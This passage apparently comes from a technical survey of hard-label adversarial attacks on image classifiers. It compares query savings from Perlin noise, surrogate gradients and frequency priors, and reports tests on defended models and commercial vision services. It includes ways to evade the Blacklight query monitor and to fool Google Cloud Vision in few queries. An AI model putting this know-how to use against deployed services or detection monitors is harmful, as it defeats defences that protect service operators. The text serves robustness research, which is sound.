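This procedure has no random steps after the initial noise. A rejection is also much more informative than in AHA or CAB, because it shows that the label depends on the noise in one particular patch, at least given the noise that remains elsewhere. A rejected Gaussian step changes every pixel slightly, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

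The difference mask helps little at this stage because Gaussian starting noise is about equally strong everywhere, so the mask favours random pixels rather than any region. PAR creates the regional contrast the mask needs by clearing noise from some patches. A BBA with a full-strength mask would then leave those patches unchanged and concentrate on the rest of the image.

In one timed run, PAR removed 0.67 units of L2 distance per query over its first 60 queries, compared with 0.04 for the Boundary Attack across 950 queries. These figures cover different stages, and large amounts of redundant noise are easiest to remove at the beginning. PAR also has to stop early to be useful. When it continued down to single-pixel patches, it used more than 800 queries on average and left a larger perturbation than stopping at 7 × 7 patches and switching to the Boundary Attack.

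Shi and colleagues attribute the method's success to the uneven sensitivity of transformers, which often tolerate the removal of noise from whole patches. The results only partly support this, since using PAR before the Boundary Attack shortened the final perturbation more on four convolutional networks (about 52%) than on eight transformers and hybrid models (about 45%).

### Starting from a pasted patch

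A targeted walk normally starts from a whole photograph of the target class, although the classifier may need only a small part of it. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) cut out that part and insert it into the original image. They use a surrogate model's saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to the model's prediction, and smooth the map so that it covers whole features such as an animal's face. They then paste patches from several target-class images at random sizes and positions, rank 50 composites by distance from the original and submit them in that order. The first one the classifier assigns the target label becomes the starting image, typically within 10 queries.

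They tested the method on 1,000 images with the BBA's usual target model and distance limit. Every run used Perlin noise and the difference mask, but not the surrogate gradient. All query counts include the queries used to find a starting image.

| Starting image and settings | 500 queries | 2,500 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest target-class photograph | 4% | 25% | 80% | 5,485 |
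| Pasted patch | 29% | 63% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, tuned settings | 32% | 74% | 96% | 1,028 |

The headline saving of 81% comes from comparing the first and last rows, so it reflects both better starting images and retuned settings. The better starting images alone save 72%. Diehl and colleagues did not test the retuned settings with the old starting images, so some of the remaining gain might be available without the patches.

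Starting from a pasted patch helps less on hard images. With this start, the BBA reaches its final success rate of 80% after about 6,900 queries (by interpolation) instead of 15,000, a reduction by a factor of 2.2. The median number of queries falls by a factor of 3.6.

Part of the early gain comes from a weak success criterion. An L2 limit of 25.89 allows every colour value in a 30 × 30 patch to change by half the brightness range, which anyone would notice. Diehl and colleagues found that some composites were within the limit before the walk began. They accept that an image visibly containing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial just because the classifier labels it a dog.

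The better starting image also requires extra information, both labelled images of the target class and a surrogate to cut them up. A simpler method needs only the images. *CGBA* (2023), whose attack estimates the boundary normal, reports that trying a few target-class images and keeping the closest boundary point significantly improves targeted attacks.

### What a good start leaves for the sampler

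*Copy and Paste* does not show how much the sampling priors still help when the attack starts from a pasted patch, because every run uses Perlin noise and the mask. Trying a walk with Gaussian noise from the same patches would show this. The mask might help more with a pasted patch than with other starting images, since it confines the search to the patch, while Perlin noise could help more or less.

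The PAR experiments do vary both the start and the sampler. Shi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks from random noise and from PAR's output, using the Boundary Attack and the BBA without a surrogate. Each run had 1,000 queries in total. The table gives median distances for four of the ImageNet classifiers:

| Target | Random start, Boundary | Random start, BBA | PAR start, Boundary | PAR start, BBA |
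|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 16.25 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 4.89 |
| VGG-19 | 8.96 | 5.44 | 4.82 | 3.26 |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 21.52 | 13.86 | 11.09 | 8.83 |
| ViT-S/32 (transformer) | 18.19 | 8.89 | 10.45 | 5.31 |

Across 12 ImageNet classifiers, replacing the Boundary Attack with the BBA shortened the median perturbation by an average of 41% from a random start and 27% from a PAR start. The BBA helped on every classifier from both starts, but always less from the PAR start. On a logarithmic scale, the PAR start reduced the gain from the BBA's sampling prior by about 40%. Changing only the start from random to PAR shortened the Boundary Attack's perturbations by 48%, slightly more than the sampling prior did from a random start.

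These percentages refer to distance, and the savings in queries are larger. In the idealised theory, the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the distance, so the prior's saving would fall from a factor of about 2.9 to about 1.9 with the better start. Some of that fall is due to the budget, because PAR typically uses 200 to 250 of the 1,000 queries, which leaves the BBA fewer queries in which to gain an advantage.

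The 40% figure may not hold for targeted attacks. In the paper's one targeted test, against a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, the BBA did worse than the Boundary Attack, with a median distance of 67.7 compared with 52.6. Brunner and colleagues found the opposite on Inception-v3, but the two experiments differed in target, step sizes and budget. The paper's targeted test also did not combine PAR with either attack.

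CAB's main experiment contains a more extreme case, in which Shi, Han and Tian also started from white-box adversarial examples made on the target model itself. These starts were less than a tenth as far from the original image as the transfer starts. From there, the Boundary Attack shortened the perturbation by 14% on average, CAB by 12% and the BBA by only 3%. They conclude that noise spread equally over all dimensions suits such small perturbations better. This agrees with the theory, in which a restricted search gradually runs out of useful directions.

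## Comparisons with attacks that estimate a gradient

HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, estimates the boundary normal instead of testing one random step at a time. It brings the current image to the boundary by binary search, adds a different small random perturbation to each of many copies and submits them all to the classifier. It multiplies each perturbation by +1 if its copy is still adversarial and by −1 if not, then averages the results to get a vector that points roughly along the normal. The attack moves the image in that direction, deeper into the adversarial region, and then uses another binary search to return to the boundary on the line towards the original image. Perturbations that fail contribute as much to the estimate as those that succeed, whereas the Boundary Attack discards its rejected steps.

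In the flat-boundary model, for a 299 × 299 colour image, HopSkipJump's average of 100 signed perturbations has a component along the normal about eight times that of a typical random direction. If the Boundary Attack accepts 16% of its steps, the 16 accepted in 100 queries add up to a direction with about six times the typical component. At 2% the figure is about three and a half, and at 0.04% most runs of 100 queries contain no accepted step. HopSkipJump's perturbations scatter around a point on the boundary, so about half land on each side however close the image is to the original. The Boundary Attack's random walk therefore gives almost as good an estimate of the normal as HopSkipJump early on, but almost no information about it later, when few steps are accepted.

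Estimating a gradient takes many queries per move. HopSkipJump starts with batches of 100 queries and enlarges them with the square root of the iteration number, so it makes fewer than ten moves in 2,000 queries and fewer than thirty in 10,000. A random walk with a useful prior could well do better at small query budgets and worse at large ones.

### The BBA and HopSkipJump on eight classifiers

Ma and colleagues compared the BBA with HopSkipJump and many later attacks against five convolutional networks and three transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet images. But they switched off the BBA's Perlin noise and region mask, leaving only the surrogate gradient, the weakest of the three priors.

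The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks, calculated by dividing the published area under each distance curve by the 9,000 queries it spans. The BBA uses Inception-ResNet-v2 as its surrogate for the two Inception targets and ResNet-50 for the rest.

| Target | HopSkipJump, average over 1,000–10,000 queries | BBA, average | HopSkipJump at 10,000 | BBA at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
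| Inception-v3 | 23.5 | 18.9 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 25.3 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| SENet-154 | 19.7 | 12.8 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| ViT | 11.4 | 13.9 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| GC ViT | 18.2 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Swin | 25.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 14.1 |

The BBA has a lower average than HopSkipJump on six of the eight models but a lower final distance on only one, SENet-154. That exception may be due to an unusually poor HopSkipJump result. The generalised Tangent Attack, which estimates the gradient in the same way and gets similar results to HopSkipJump on most of the other models, reaches 5.4 on SENet-154.

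Xu and colleagues give the intermediate distances for two of the targets. On Inception-v4, the BBA leads at 2,000 queries, with a distance of 28.4 against HopSkipJump's 44.5. HopSkipJump overtakes it at about 6,600 queries, by interpolation. On Swin, a transformer, the BBA leads until about 6,300 queries.

The BBA's early lead carries over to transformers, but on the plain vision transformer (ViT) it is brief and depends on the surrogate. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the BBA is already slightly behind HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries (20.1 against 19.4). It does better with ConViT, a surrogate closer to the target that combines features of transformers and convolutional networks, and leads at 2,000 queries with 16.2. But HopSkipJump reaches 9.0 by 5,000 queries, while the BBA is still at 8.6 after 10,000.

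In targeted attacks, the lead lasts about twice as long, until roughly 13,000 queries on Inception-v4 and 12,500 on Swin. HopSkipJump also starts these attacks from a photograph far from the original, and it is still far away after its first few steps.

These comparisons do not show where the full BBA ranks. In Brunner's retuned ablation, which used targeted attacks on Inception-v3, adding Perlin noise and the mask to the surrogate cut the median number of queries by a factor of about four. If the same factor held for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, the full BBA would be at about 15.5 after 2,000 queries, ahead of most of the newer attacks at that budget. This estimate is a guess, and it would probably be too optimistic at larger budgets, where smooth noise runs out of useful directions.

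The weight of 0.3 that Ma and colleagues gave the surrogate may also have hurt the BBA, since much smaller values worked better in Brunner's later tests. The benchmark has no run of the unbiased Boundary Attack, so it can't show how much the BBA's surrogate contributed.

### The same priors in newer attacks

Later attacks dropped the random walk but kept the priors. The table shows the mean distances that Xu and colleagues report for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. Inception-ResNet-v2 is the only surrogate model used in these results.

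| Attack | Prior | 2,000 queries | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.5 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.2 | 23.3 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| BBA | surrogate only | 28.4 | 20.7 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| SurFree | low frequencies | 38.5 | 26.4 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 13.8 |
| GeoDA | low frequencies | 20.1 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| QEBA | subspace | 16.5 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
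| SQBA | surrogate | 19.0 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Prior-OPT | surrogate | 18.1 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT | surrogate | 14.0 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's procedure but draws the perturbations from a smaller subspace, such as low DCT frequencies or small noise images enlarged to full size, so comparing the two is close to an ablation of the restricted subspace. On Inception-v4, QEBA needs about 3,200 queries to match HopSkipJump's result with 10,000, which is 3.2 times fewer. On Swin it needs about 6,800, only 1.5 times fewer.

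ARS-OPT, the surrogate-free attack of Xu and colleagues, provides a cleaner test. They ran it once with random vectors from the whole image space and once with vectors from a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions. The subspace version needs about 4,500 queries on Inception-v4 and about 5,800 on Swin to match the distance that the full-space version reaches after 10,000. The subspace therefore reduces the number of queries by factors of 2.2 and 1.7, far less than it reduces the dimension, which falls 29-fold for Inception-v4 and 16-fold for Swin.

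Perlin noise cut the random walk's queries by a factor of about 3, so a subspace gives a similar saving to an attack that already uses every label. The prior evidently not only reduces wasteful sampling but also adds information about the direction of the boundary's normal, which the attack would otherwise have to get from labels.

GeoDA also estimates the normal from a batch of labels. It treats the boundary as locally flat and draws its perturbations from low DCT frequencies. SurFree and Triangle Attack also use low frequencies but don't estimate a gradient. They try one direction at a time and use plane geometry to choose where along it to look for a closer adversarial image.

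Triangle Attack shows the risk of a tight restriction. On ViT it reaches 12.1 after 2,000 queries, better than HopSkipJump, GeoDA or SurFree, but only 10.1 after 10,000. On Inception-v4 it goes from 25.9 to 22.1 between the same query counts. Ma and colleagues set its frequency mask to a tenth of the frequency range, while SurFree used half and kept improving. The early stall looks like the one Brunner found with coarse Perlin noise, but Triangle Attack and SurFree differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the cutoff.

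### Surrogate gradients, from one to five

SQBA combines HopSkipJump's gradient estimate with a surrogate's gradient. On Inception-v4, it matches HopSkipJump's 10,000-query result after about 4,700 queries. It also beats the BBA throughout, though both use the same surrogate.

With one surrogate on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT needs about 3,200 queries to reach the distance that Sign-OPT, its surrogate-free baseline, reaches after 10,000. But after 1,000 queries, Prior-OPT's distance is still 49.3, compared with 38.8 for the BBA and 26.1 for SQBA, because it uses about 200 queries for every gradient estimate. On Swin with a ResNet-50 surrogate, the BBA is also ahead at 2,000 queries, with a distance of 29.4 compared with 39.5 for Prior-OPT.

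Ma and colleagues then increased the number of surrogates from one to five. The table shows Prior-OPT's mean distance in untargeted attacks at two budgets. The row for no surrogate shows Sign-OPT.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 | GC ViT, 2,000 | GC ViT, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 | 35.8 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 39.4 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 5.9 |
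| 2 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 16.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |

On ResNet-101, most of the gain comes from the first surrogate, ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family. ResNet-50 barely helps against Swin at 10,000 queries, and the large improvement there comes when ConViT is added as the second surrogate. Much of that improvement is due to the kind of model added rather than the use of two surrogates. On Swin, Prior-OPT reaches 5.6 with ConViT alone, 9.6 with ResNet-50 alone, and 4.9 with both.

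A badly matched surrogate can make the attack worse. On ViT, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as the surrogate ends at 5.2, while plain Sign-OPT ends at 4.6. Measuring a prior takes queries, and an uninformative prior doesn't help enough to make up for them.

Surrogates can help even when they were trained differently from the target. Ma and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, using surrogates trained only on ImageNet labels. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached the distance limit of 12.27 on 19% of images, compared with 51% for Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 90% for Prior-OPT with five surrogates.

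Targeted attacks partly reverse these results. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT is at 19.8 and Sign-OPT at 16.3. Prior-Sign-OPT, which uses one query and one sign per surrogate, does better than both at 11.7. Ma and colleagues suggest that the surrogates align poorly with the attacked model here, so Prior-OPT's extra binary searches are not worth the queries they use. A plausible reason for the poor alignment is that the direction that leads to the target class in the attacked model may never reach that class in the surrogate. The attack then has to choose a substitute class for the surrogate, and the resulting gradient describes a different boundary.

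### PARS-OPT and the overlap between priors

PARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues published in December 2025, keeps Prior-OPT's surrogate gradients and adds momentum. It mixes the current search direction with a running record of earlier updates, estimates the gradient at this mixed direction and uses the estimate to update both the search direction and the record. On Inception-v4, it lowers Prior-OPT's distance at 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 14.0 but makes little difference by 10,000. On Swin, with only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it lowers the final distance from 9.6 to 5.0.

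Its variants also test whether a subspace and a surrogate are worth having together. In the BBA, Perlin noise helped with or without a surrogate. Here the answer depends on the budget and the number of surrogates:

| Final or early distance, Inception-v4 | Full space | Subspace |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate, 2,000 queries | 46.6 | 25.0 |
| One surrogate, 2,000 queries | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| Two surrogates, 2,000 queries | 9.9 | 20.5 |
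| No surrogate, 10,000 queries | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| One surrogate, 10,000 queries | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Two surrogates, 10,000 queries | 3.1 | 3.5 |

With two surrogates, restricting the random vectors doubles the early distance. The break-even condition does not predict this, because the surrogate gradients are not restricted and the random vectors should become more useful. The cause could be step sizes or other settings that suit only one version.

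For targeted attacks, the subspace is a better prior than a surrogate. The version that uses only the subspace reaches the lowest distance of all after 20,000 queries, 7.4 on Inception-v4 and 3.8 on Swin. Adding one or two surrogates slightly increases the distance on both models.

### Unequal starting points

A surrogate can also supply the starting image. Ma and colleagues tested the effect in the benchmark by rerunning three attacks from adversarial examples made on the surrogate with PGD. Each arrow in the table points from the result with the ordinary start to the result with the PGD start.

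| Attack | ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | 11.8 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 4.0 | 28.4 → 20.4 | 14.2 → 11.3 |
| SQBA | 7.2 → 5.7 | 3.6 → 3.0 | 19.0 → 16.9 | 7.4 → 7.0 |
| Prior-OPT | 7.1 → 3.8 | 2.2 → 2.1 | 18.1 → 12.2 | 4.0 → 4.5 |

The BBA gains most from the new start. On ResNet-101, its distance at 2,000 queries falls by more than half, which puts it slightly ahead of SQBA, so SQBA's early advantage on that model did not come from its sampling. By 10,000 queries SQBA is ahead again. On Inception-v4, the PGD start improves Prior-OPT's results at low query counts but worsens them at high ones, perhaps because it leads the search to a part of the boundary that is nearby but not the closest.

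All the targeted runs for a given class start from the same photograph, which is fair within the benchmark. But Ma and colleagues always target the next class in ImageNet's numbering. Neighbouring classes are often related, such as two breeds of dog, so these attacks are probably easier than those of Brunner and colleagues, who chose targets at random. Distances from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

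### Hard-label attacks of 2026

The two attacks from 2026 use no surrogate and apply their prior at the start of the search. Both limit the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value, and look for a pattern of signs, with a plus for each value to raise and a minus for each value to lower.

In January, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced DPAttack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It keeps the frequency prior but reads it off the image under attack:

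1. Divide the image into small blocks and take the DCT of each.
2. For every frequency, measure how much its coefficient varies between blocks.
3. Draw random noise with the same variation at each frequency, transform it back to pixels and keep only the signs.

This uses no queries. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the signs form patches instead of pixel-sized specks. The attack then improves the pattern by flipping groups of signs, keeping each run of equal signs together.

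Liu and colleagues justify the choice by adding noise to one frequency at a time and measuring how much the classifier's loss changes. For a vision transformer, this sensitivity correlates well with the variation in clean images (0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels). For ResNet-50, the colour correlations are above 0.9, but the brightness correlation is only 0.03, and the models are most sensitive to the brightness channel.

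The starting direction works on ResNet-50 all the same. The boundary lies at a mean L∞ distance of 0.078 along it, compared with 0.363 along Gaussian noise. An ablation on a vision transformer with 500 queries per image then varied both the start and the search:

| Starting direction | Success, older search with fixed blocks | Success, search that keeps runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
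| Same sign everywhere | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Frequency prior | 75.5% | 85.5% |

With the older search, the frequency prior gains 23 points over Gaussian noise, but so does uniformly brightening the image, which is the lowest-frequency change possible. The prior's more detailed pattern helps only when the search is designed to preserve it. The 10-point difference in the right-hand column is only suggestive, because each setting used 200 images.

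At very small query budgets, DPAttack far outperforms attacks like those in the L2 benchmark. Within 50 queries at an L∞ limit of 0.05, it fools ResNet-50 on 55% of images, compared with 6% for HopSkipJump. The HopSkipJump results may be unreliable, though, because its success rate rises only from 15% at 100 queries to 21% at 5,000, whereas in other tests it keeps getting closer to the original image.

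GuidedRay, which Yuan and colleagues published in September, is a targeted attack whose prior is one or more photographs of the target class, not frequencies or surrogates. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to a photograph, takes the signs of the difference between the result and the image under attack, and uses one query to test whether that direction reaches the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of directions from target-class photographs reach the class at some distance, compared with 0.5% from photographs of other classes.

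With one photograph and a lenient limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeds on 40% of images within 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJump on 36%. GuidedRay's success rate rises to 77% with 30 photographs, but the other attacks received only one, so the higher figure reflects the extra data as well as the method. Yuan and colleagues exclude SQBA and Prior-OPT because those attacks need a surrogate. This keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether an attacker who has both a surrogate and target-class photographs should use the surrogate or the photographs first.

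## Tests on defended models and a commercial service

Most of the experiments so far used undefended classifiers. Smooth noise could help an attack more against a defended model, because many defences filter out fine detail. It could also help less, if the defence changes which directions are adversarial.

### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

The Adversarial Vision Challenge at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2018 tested attacks against models from other teams, so attackers could not choose an easy target. More than 60 teams took part. The organisers ran each attack against the five most robust models at the time, on 200 secret images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 queries per image. An attack's score was its median L2 distance over all images and models.

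For the untargeted track, Brunner and colleagues submitted an attack with no walk. It adds a random pattern of fixed length to the original image and queries the model. Whenever the label changes, it shortens the pattern by binary search, then continues trying random patterns. For the targeted track, they used the Boundary Attack with Perlin noise and surrogate gradients, but had no time to add the region mask. The last column of the table converts their distances to the typical change per colour value.

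| Attack | Sampling | Median L2 distance | Change on the 256-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, untargeted | Gaussian noise | 11.15 | 26 |
| Random guessing, untargeted | Perlin noise | 4.28 | 10 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | no priors | 20.2 | 46 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Perlin noise | 15.1 | 35 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | Perlin noise + surrogates | 9.5 | 22 |

Perlin noise shortened the perturbation by 62% in random guessing, which was enough for a top-ten place in the untargeted track. In the targeted track, it shortened the perturbation by 25%, the surrogates shortened it by another 37%, and the combined attack came second. Its perturbations were still large, with a median change of 22 levels, compared with the 13 that Brunner and colleagues allowed on ImageNet.

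Random guessing gives an unusually direct measure of how well the noise suits the boundary, because the perturbation is only noise. The distance at which a random direction crosses a flat boundary is inversely proportional to its alignment with the boundary normal. Reducing the distance by a factor of 2.6 therefore takes about 2.6 times the typical alignment, or 6.8 times its square. Perlin noise at the frequency used here, 5, spans at most 216 of the 12,288 dimensions. If the noise covered all 216 evenly, those dimensions would hold about 12% of the normal's squared length, 6.8 times their proportional share of 1.8%. This rough estimate suggests that low frequencies held more than their proportional share of these robust models' normals, but still only a minority of the squared length.

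The smaller gain in the targeted track is not surprising, because the targeted walk starts from a photograph with edges that smooth steps cannot cancel and has only 1,000 queries to move away from that photograph. The challenge fixed the number of queries and measured distance, so its results do not show how many queries the priors save.

### Why the surrogates helped more than on ImageNet

In the ImageNet ablation, the surrogate was the weakest prior. Brunner and colleagues attribute its larger effect in the challenge to a better choice of surrogates. On ImageNet they used one ordinary network, and direct transfer attacks from it succeeded on only 9% of images. In the challenge they combined two public baseline models, a ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

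Most of the winning defences also used adversarial training, usually with adversarial examples made for several other models. The surrogates therefore had more in common with their targets than the ordinary surrogate had with Inception-v3. The small query budget probably helped too, since a surrogate's advantage was largest in the first few hundred queries of the earlier untargeted ImageNet test. None of the published runs used the surrogates without Perlin noise, so the surrogates' separate effect is unknown.

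Most of the other successful attacks transferred PGD examples from much larger ensembles of adversarially trained models. Brunner and colleagues beat most of them with two weaker surrogates, which supports their view that random sampling makes better use of an imperfect gradient than direct transfer does.

The original argument for Perlin noise was that it would survive filtering. The challenge did not test this, because denoising, which was common among the winning defences of a similar competition in 2017, was absent in 2018. The gains from Perlin noise therefore need another explanation. One possibility is that adversarially trained models are more sensitive to smooth patterns.

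### JPEG compression and reduced colour depth

Guo and colleagues tested the argument about filters. They preprocessed ResNet-50's inputs with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction of each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels. They used 1,000 images that the model still classified correctly after the transformation, so that errors caused by the defence itself would not count as successful attacks.

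The unbiased Boundary Attack made no progress against either defence. LF-BA reduced the average squared error to about 0.001, the usual threshold for success, after 30,000 queries. It required no knowledge of which transformation the model applied, but it still needed many more queries than on the undefended model. The number of queries saved by using low frequencies cannot be calculated, because the unbiased attack never reached the same error.

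JPEG shows why the frequency matters. It divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, takes the DCT of each block and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step fixed for its frequency. With the usual brightness table at quality 75, the step is 8 for the block's average and about 50 for the finest pattern.

A brightness perturbation that changes a typical pixel by 8 levels has a squared error of 0.001. If it is spread evenly over all frequencies, it changes each coefficient by about 8. The highest-frequency coefficients of a photograph are usually close to zero, and JPEG rounds them to zero unless they reach 25, so it removes most of this change. If the perturbation contains only the lowest frequencies, with $r = 1/8$, it changes the three lowest coefficients of each block by roughly 25 to 50. The rounding steps there are 8 or less, so nearly all of the change survives.

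Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to the nearest allowed one, rather than filtering by frequency. Guo and colleagues nevertheless apply the same reasoning to it, arguing that denoising transformations rarely affect low frequencies. With eight allowed values, spaced about 36 brightness levels apart, a typical change of 8 brightness levels pushes about 18% of the pixel values across a rounding threshold, whether the perturbation is smooth or rough.

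The location of those values may explain the difference. In an even region such as a sky, neighbouring pixels are close to the same threshold, so a smooth perturbation moves whole patches across it. A rough perturbation moves scattered pixels across it, and a classifier may largely average these out. The experiment does not test this explanation, and the two attacks differ in how they set δ as well as in their noise.

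JPEG offers little protection today against an attacker who plans for it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG at quality 60, accuracy was 40% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 8% against one who knew about it. The informed attacker had gradients and tried both a pixel-level and a low-frequency perturbation on each page. The 8% figure counts the worst result for each page, so it does not show how much the low-frequency perturbation contributed.

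### Where the prior stops helping: adversarial training

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test on an adversarially trained model, repeating their ablation of DPAttack on a WideResNet-50 with 500 queries per image. DPAttack searches over patterns of signs instead of taking a random walk. The table gives the success rates.

| Starting direction | Older search with fixed blocks | Search that keeps runs together |
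|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Same sign everywhere | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency prior | 28.5% | 47.0% |

With the newer search, the frequency prior beats Gaussian noise by 5 percentage points, compared with 15 on the undefended vision transformer. The 5-point difference could be due to chance, because each setting used 200 images. With the older search, the prior beats Gaussian noise by 12 points but does far worse than brightening the whole image.

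Uniform brightening is itself a low-frequency change, so these results do not mean that low-frequency changes have stopped working. The finer pattern that DPAttack derives from the image's own spectrum, however, no longer gives an advantage. A starting direction made of random coloured squares did about as well as the frequency prior, at 48.0%, and the full attack, which tries both, reached 50.5%.

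The small gain suggests that a good match between spectra does not guarantee a large saving. According to the sensitivity measurements that Liu and colleagues use to justify the prior, it should suit the robust model well. In the brightness channel, the robust model's sensitivity to each frequency has a correlation of 0.70 with the variation in clean images at that frequency, far higher than for the undefended ResNet-50. The correlations are negative in the two colour channels, at −0.17 and −0.41, but these channels matter much less.

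The search may explain the contrast with the 2018 challenge. Random guessing cannot improve a bad direction, so its results depend on the distribution it draws from. DPAttack can improve a poor start by flipping signs, and its newer search does this well enough to reach 42% even from Gaussian noise.

DPAttack's overall lead is also small on robust models. With 1,000 queries, its better version succeeded on 50.5% of ImageNet images, against 45.0% for the best attack without the frequency prior. On CIFAR-10, a data set of 32 × 32 images, the figures were 22.5% and 20.5%. HopSkipJump's success rates were 10.5% on ImageNet and 4.5% on CIFAR-10.

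Ma and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained models, again with the BBA's Perlin noise switched off. Prior-OPT did best when it used two adversarially trained surrogates, which fits the pattern in the 2018 challenge.

### Purified inputs and monitored queries

Diffusion purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. It adds a moderate amount of random noise, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) tested it on perturbations of an image's pixels and of the strength and position of its frequency components.

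The perturbations lay mainly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at middle to low frequencies for two transformers. Purification restored accuracy on all three models, and it helped the transformers more than ResNet-50, so smoothness alone evidently does not let a perturbation survive purification. Purification also lowered accuracy on clean images by between 5.6% and 8.6%, depending on the model.

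However, this is weak evidence about LF-BA. Amerehi and Healy used gradients to build each perturbation against the classifier and purified it afterwards. Their method also heavily penalised the perturbation's length, which may have made the perturbation easier to remove. A hard-label walk would query the purifier and classifier together and keep only the steps that are still adversarial after purification. It is not known whether smooth noise would save queries in that setting.

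A defender can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. Blacklight stores fingerprints of recent queries and flags an attack when too many of them match. Liu and colleagues found that it detected HopSkipJump in every run, after 9 queries on average. They did not test the Boundary Attack, but its successive queries also differ only slightly. If Blacklight detected such an attack after ten queries, cutting the attack from 15,000 queries to 3,000 would not help it avoid detection.

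Blacklight also detected DPAttack, which uses smooth patterns, in 78% of runs when the block size was fixed. Adding Gaussian noise to each query reduced the detection rate to zero and raised the success rate within 100 queries from 22% to 41%. The rough noise helped against this defence because it made similar queries look different.

### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. The attacker doesn't know the full set of labels, and many of them overlap. Brunner and colleagues therefore defined success by the words in the labels instead of by a single class. To get a photo of a person labeled as a bear, they required the top label to contain "bear" and ruled out any label containing words such as "face" or "person". The attack produced a suitable image after 346 queries. In a second example, it removed "pedestrian" and related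 labels from a street scene after 1,000 queries. They describe both perturbations as small enough to fool an unsuspecting person, although the one in the bear example was still visible.

Guo and colleagues required the attack to produce a top label that was not in the original list, with a squared error of at most 0.001. In their example, LF-BA changed the top label of a dog photograph from "dog breed" to "close-up", and the perturbation was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The unbiased attack had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. "Close-up" may well describe the photograph correctly, so this is an error only in a weak sense.

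These demonstrations from 2018 and 2019 show that a biased walk could fool a deployed service with a practical number of queries. They provide almost no evidence of how many queries the bias saves on average, because they cover a handful of images chosen for display and only Guo and colleagues show an unbiased run for comparison. The service has also changed since then.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial services with randomly chosen ImageNet images, allowing each colour value to change by up to 5% of its range. On Google Cloud Vision, DPAttack succeeded on every image, using 19 queries on average. ADBA, an earlier attack that also searches over signs, succeeded on 53%. On Tencent's service, DPAttack succeeded on 75% of images and ADBA on 33%.

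The limit is more lenient than the one Guo and colleagues used, since changing every value by the full 5% gives a squared error of 0.0025, two and a half times their limit. ADBA also starts by brightening the whole image, so both attacks begin with a smooth pattern, and they search differently. The test therefore doesn't isolate the contribution of low frequencies, but it does show that label-only attacks on commercial services now need very few queries.

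## Frequency-controlled experiments: what the savings reveal

Low-frequency sampling saves queries even on undefended models, where there is no filter for smooth noise to get past. Something about the classifiers themselves must therefore favour it. Three explanations are possible:

- A random low-frequency direction is more likely to be adversarial than a random direction from the whole image space.
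- The shortest adversarial perturbation is itself low-frequency.
- Any restriction to a smaller space would save as many queries, and low frequencies are just a convenient choice.

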